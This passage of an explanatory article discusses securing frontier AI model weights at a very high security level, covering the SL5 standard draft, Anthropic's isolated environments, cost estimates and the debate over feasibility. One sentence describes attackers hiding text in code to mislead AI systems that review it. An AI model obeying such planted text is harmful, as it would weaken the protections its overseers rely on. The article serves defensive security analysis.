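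The task force behind the draft began work in March 2025 and includes about 100 engineers and specialists from AI labs, government and datacenter companies. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the activation period as three to six months. This first version of the standard therefore concentrates on things that companies can't add quickly, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

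### Anthropic's isolated environments

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly proposed a very small copy of its main workflows under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical protection. It later aimed to list the necessary components and estimate costs by May 15, according to its *Previous goals*.

On May 5, Anthropic moved this deadline to September 30 because it wanted to use the same resources for ordinary security improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and warned that it might give the project a lower priority.

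In October, Anthropic reported that it had built the prototype and begun putting some of the necessary controls into production. Most of the effort went into environments where it could run workloads and test how much productivity it would lose, though it gave no figure for the loss. It expected to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future" but gave no date.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the doubt in May, because serving a model is much easier to isolate than a whole research program. Even on an isolated network, a computer can still run whatever software its administrators load, and Anthropic hasn't said how far it will limit that.

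The prototype also didn't focus on physical security, so it provides little information about attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop. Anthropic added a separate goal for datacenter physical security in October, as it prepared to build more of its own datacenters.

| Design | Does it meet (b)? | Code that remains near the weights | Who can change the code | What people give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's datacenter | Yes, on paper | Fixed serving software and hardware firmware | Presumably a small staff on site | Easy access and quick updates |
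| Apple's service on its own chips | Yes, in use | An operating system and inference software | Apple, through a logged release | Remote repair, full logs, code compiled while running |
| Apple's service at Google | Yes, once fully protected | Also NVIDIA, Intel and Google components | Apple approves all software | The same, with more companies to trust |
| Thiergart and colleagues' enclaves | Yes, on paper | Signed code for training, research and serving | Code signers | Public access and interactive coding |
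| Anthropic's environments | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Some productivity |

### What the restrictions cost

Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 datacenters would cost tens of billions of dollars and need government support. That estimate covers the datacenters themselves as well as their security, so it doesn't show how much the restrictions add.

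A rough calculation can start from Liu and colleagues' figure of $530 million for an ordinary cluster of 10,000 GPUs over three years. Suppose the owner hires 30 more people as guards, technicians, code signers and key managers, and each costs $250,000 a year:

30 × $250,000 × 3 = $22.5 million

This adds about 4% to the cost of the cluster. At the same rate, a site with 1,000 GPUs would cost about $53 million, and if it needed the same 30 people, they would add 42% to that cost. Small pilot sites therefore cost the least to try, although they cost the most per answer.

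Thirty people is a reasonable number. Keeping two vetted employees in the protected area at all times takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs, before allowing for vacations.

Judging by tests of ASCEND-CC and GuardNN, the restrictions barely slow the accelerators. Updating the serving software less often may cost more. Suppose engineers elsewhere make this software 3% more efficient every month, and the secure site installs a new version every four months. Its software would be two months out of date on average, so the site would need about 6% more accelerators to produce the same number of answers. For a $530 million cluster, that adds about $32 million, which is more than the cost of the additional staff.

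Apple's experience suggests that a large service can keep the same model for a few months. Dittmar and colleagues got answers from the same model throughout their experiments, which ran from December 2025 to early March 2026, even though Apple announced a new model in January. But Apple includes the service with its devices, whereas a company that sells access to a frontier model would risk losing customers to competitors with newer models.

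Missing features may also drive customers away. Image generation, fine-tuning and open-ended research would run on machines outside the secure site, preferably using models the company could tolerate having stolen. If customers want those features from the strongest model, the company has to either refuse or keep a less protected copy of that model's weights.

A cheaper option is to keep a small secure site in reserve. Nevo proposes that the US Defense or Energy Department build pilot facilities for inference but not for large-scale training. These could run sensitive government work and host a model if its developers discover after training that it needs exceptional protection. The model's ordinary users would lose most or all access, but the company wouldn't have to rebuild its whole service in advance.

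### Whether AI makes minimal software affordable

A serving-only site needs smaller, better-checked programs than companies use now, and someone has to write them. Nevo points out that a leading lab's codebase can contain billions of lines. Rewriting all of it would be a huge project even with AI, but a serving-only site needs only the code that can affect the weights.

Suppose the gateway, loader and serving engine come to 10,000 lines. At the rate of the seL4 proof, which took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, proving them correct by hand would take

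10,000 ÷ 8,700 × 20 ≈ 23 person-years

At $250,000 per person-year, this costs about $6 million, roughly 1% of the price of the cluster. A large AI company could afford that without help from AI. The main difficulty was time, since a team of ten would need more than two years, and the engineers would have changed the model and the engine long before then.

AI largely removes this difficulty for small programs, as Claude's proofs for open-source libraries suggest. Nevo proposes government research on rewriting too. It would build on TRACTOR, DARPA's program for translating C code into Rust, and replace insecure dependencies with verified alternatives.

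An AI that rewrites code may also introduce mistakes. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could hide text in code to mislead the AI systems that review or strengthen it, but such text can't mislead a proof checker.

Using AI to rewrite software cheaply doesn't help much with firmware, because the owner usually lacks the source code and detailed hardware documentation. The SL5 draft also requires accelerators to accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed. This stops intruders from installing their own firmware, but it also stops the owner from installing a smaller replacement unless the manufacturer signs it. AI therefore makes minimal serving software affordable, but NVIDIA and other suppliers still decide how much code runs beneath it.

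### The dispute over feasibility

Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that reached a similar conclusion about existing datacenters and labs. RAND's claim that engineers could build a secure inference facility today is consistent with both conclusions, because it concerns a new building that would only run inference. Nevo also recommends starting with inference and expects full-scale sites to follow.

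The disagreement about timing is sharper. The SL5 task force is planning mainly for a lab that is about to fully automate its own research, and it aims for 2028 or 2029. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the buildings and accelerators in the SL5 draft will arrive one or two years after companies first need them. A small inference site is more likely to be ready in time, but it wouldn't protect the copies of the weights that researchers use.

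Companies need the government's help with some of this work. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks can ever be thorough enough, or whether the government would have to help. Nevo wants the government to share anti-tampering protections it has so far kept to itself, and to map where AI hardware comes from. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also calls for the Commerce Department to map these supply chains and discourage the use of Chinese components. The report that TIME describes predicts that China will delay shipments of generators, transformers and other parts, which could hold up any new datacenter.

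Some security specialists think that no such measures would stop a determined state. SL5's supporters sometimes describe the goal as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority operation fails to steal the weights within two years. Skeptics reply that nobody can protect a file in constant use that well, and that the only reliable defense is not to create the model. They add that spies have methods missing from RAND's list, and that perfect enforcement is useless if the rules have a gap. For example, Bond and Anderson broke the bank module even though it followed its rules exactly.

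Even meeting the supporters' goal would leave a considerable risk of theft if several companies have similar models. If five companies each have an independent 80–90% chance of keeping their weights secure for two years, the chance that all five succeed is 33–59%. A state that would settle for any frontier model can also attack the least protected company first, so one very secure datacenter may do little to keep the technology from spreading.

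The skeptics' argument is weaker if the goal is only to delay theft. If a company replaces its best model every four months, a theft that takes a year yields a model several generations old. A serving-only site that forces attackers to bribe staff or alter hardware could plausibly cause such a delay, and would give the owner more chances to catch them. Delay helps much less if the model can do something permanently dangerous, such as help design a biological weapon, because an old copy can still do it.

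Skeptics also doubt that companies would adopt the full measures, even if they worked. In their experience, organizations reject strict isolation as impractical, adopt something weaker and treat it as equivalent. Nevo gives an economic reason to expect this. A company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and if it alone spends heavily on security, it falls behind its competitors.

The SL5 draft doesn't fully guard against weak substitutes, because a company's own security chief would certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. Nevo's proposal would be a tougher test. Every three months, government teams led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and real insider credentials. The company would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. But if a team failed to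 get in within three months, that wouldn't show that a state with several years and a billion dollars would also fail.
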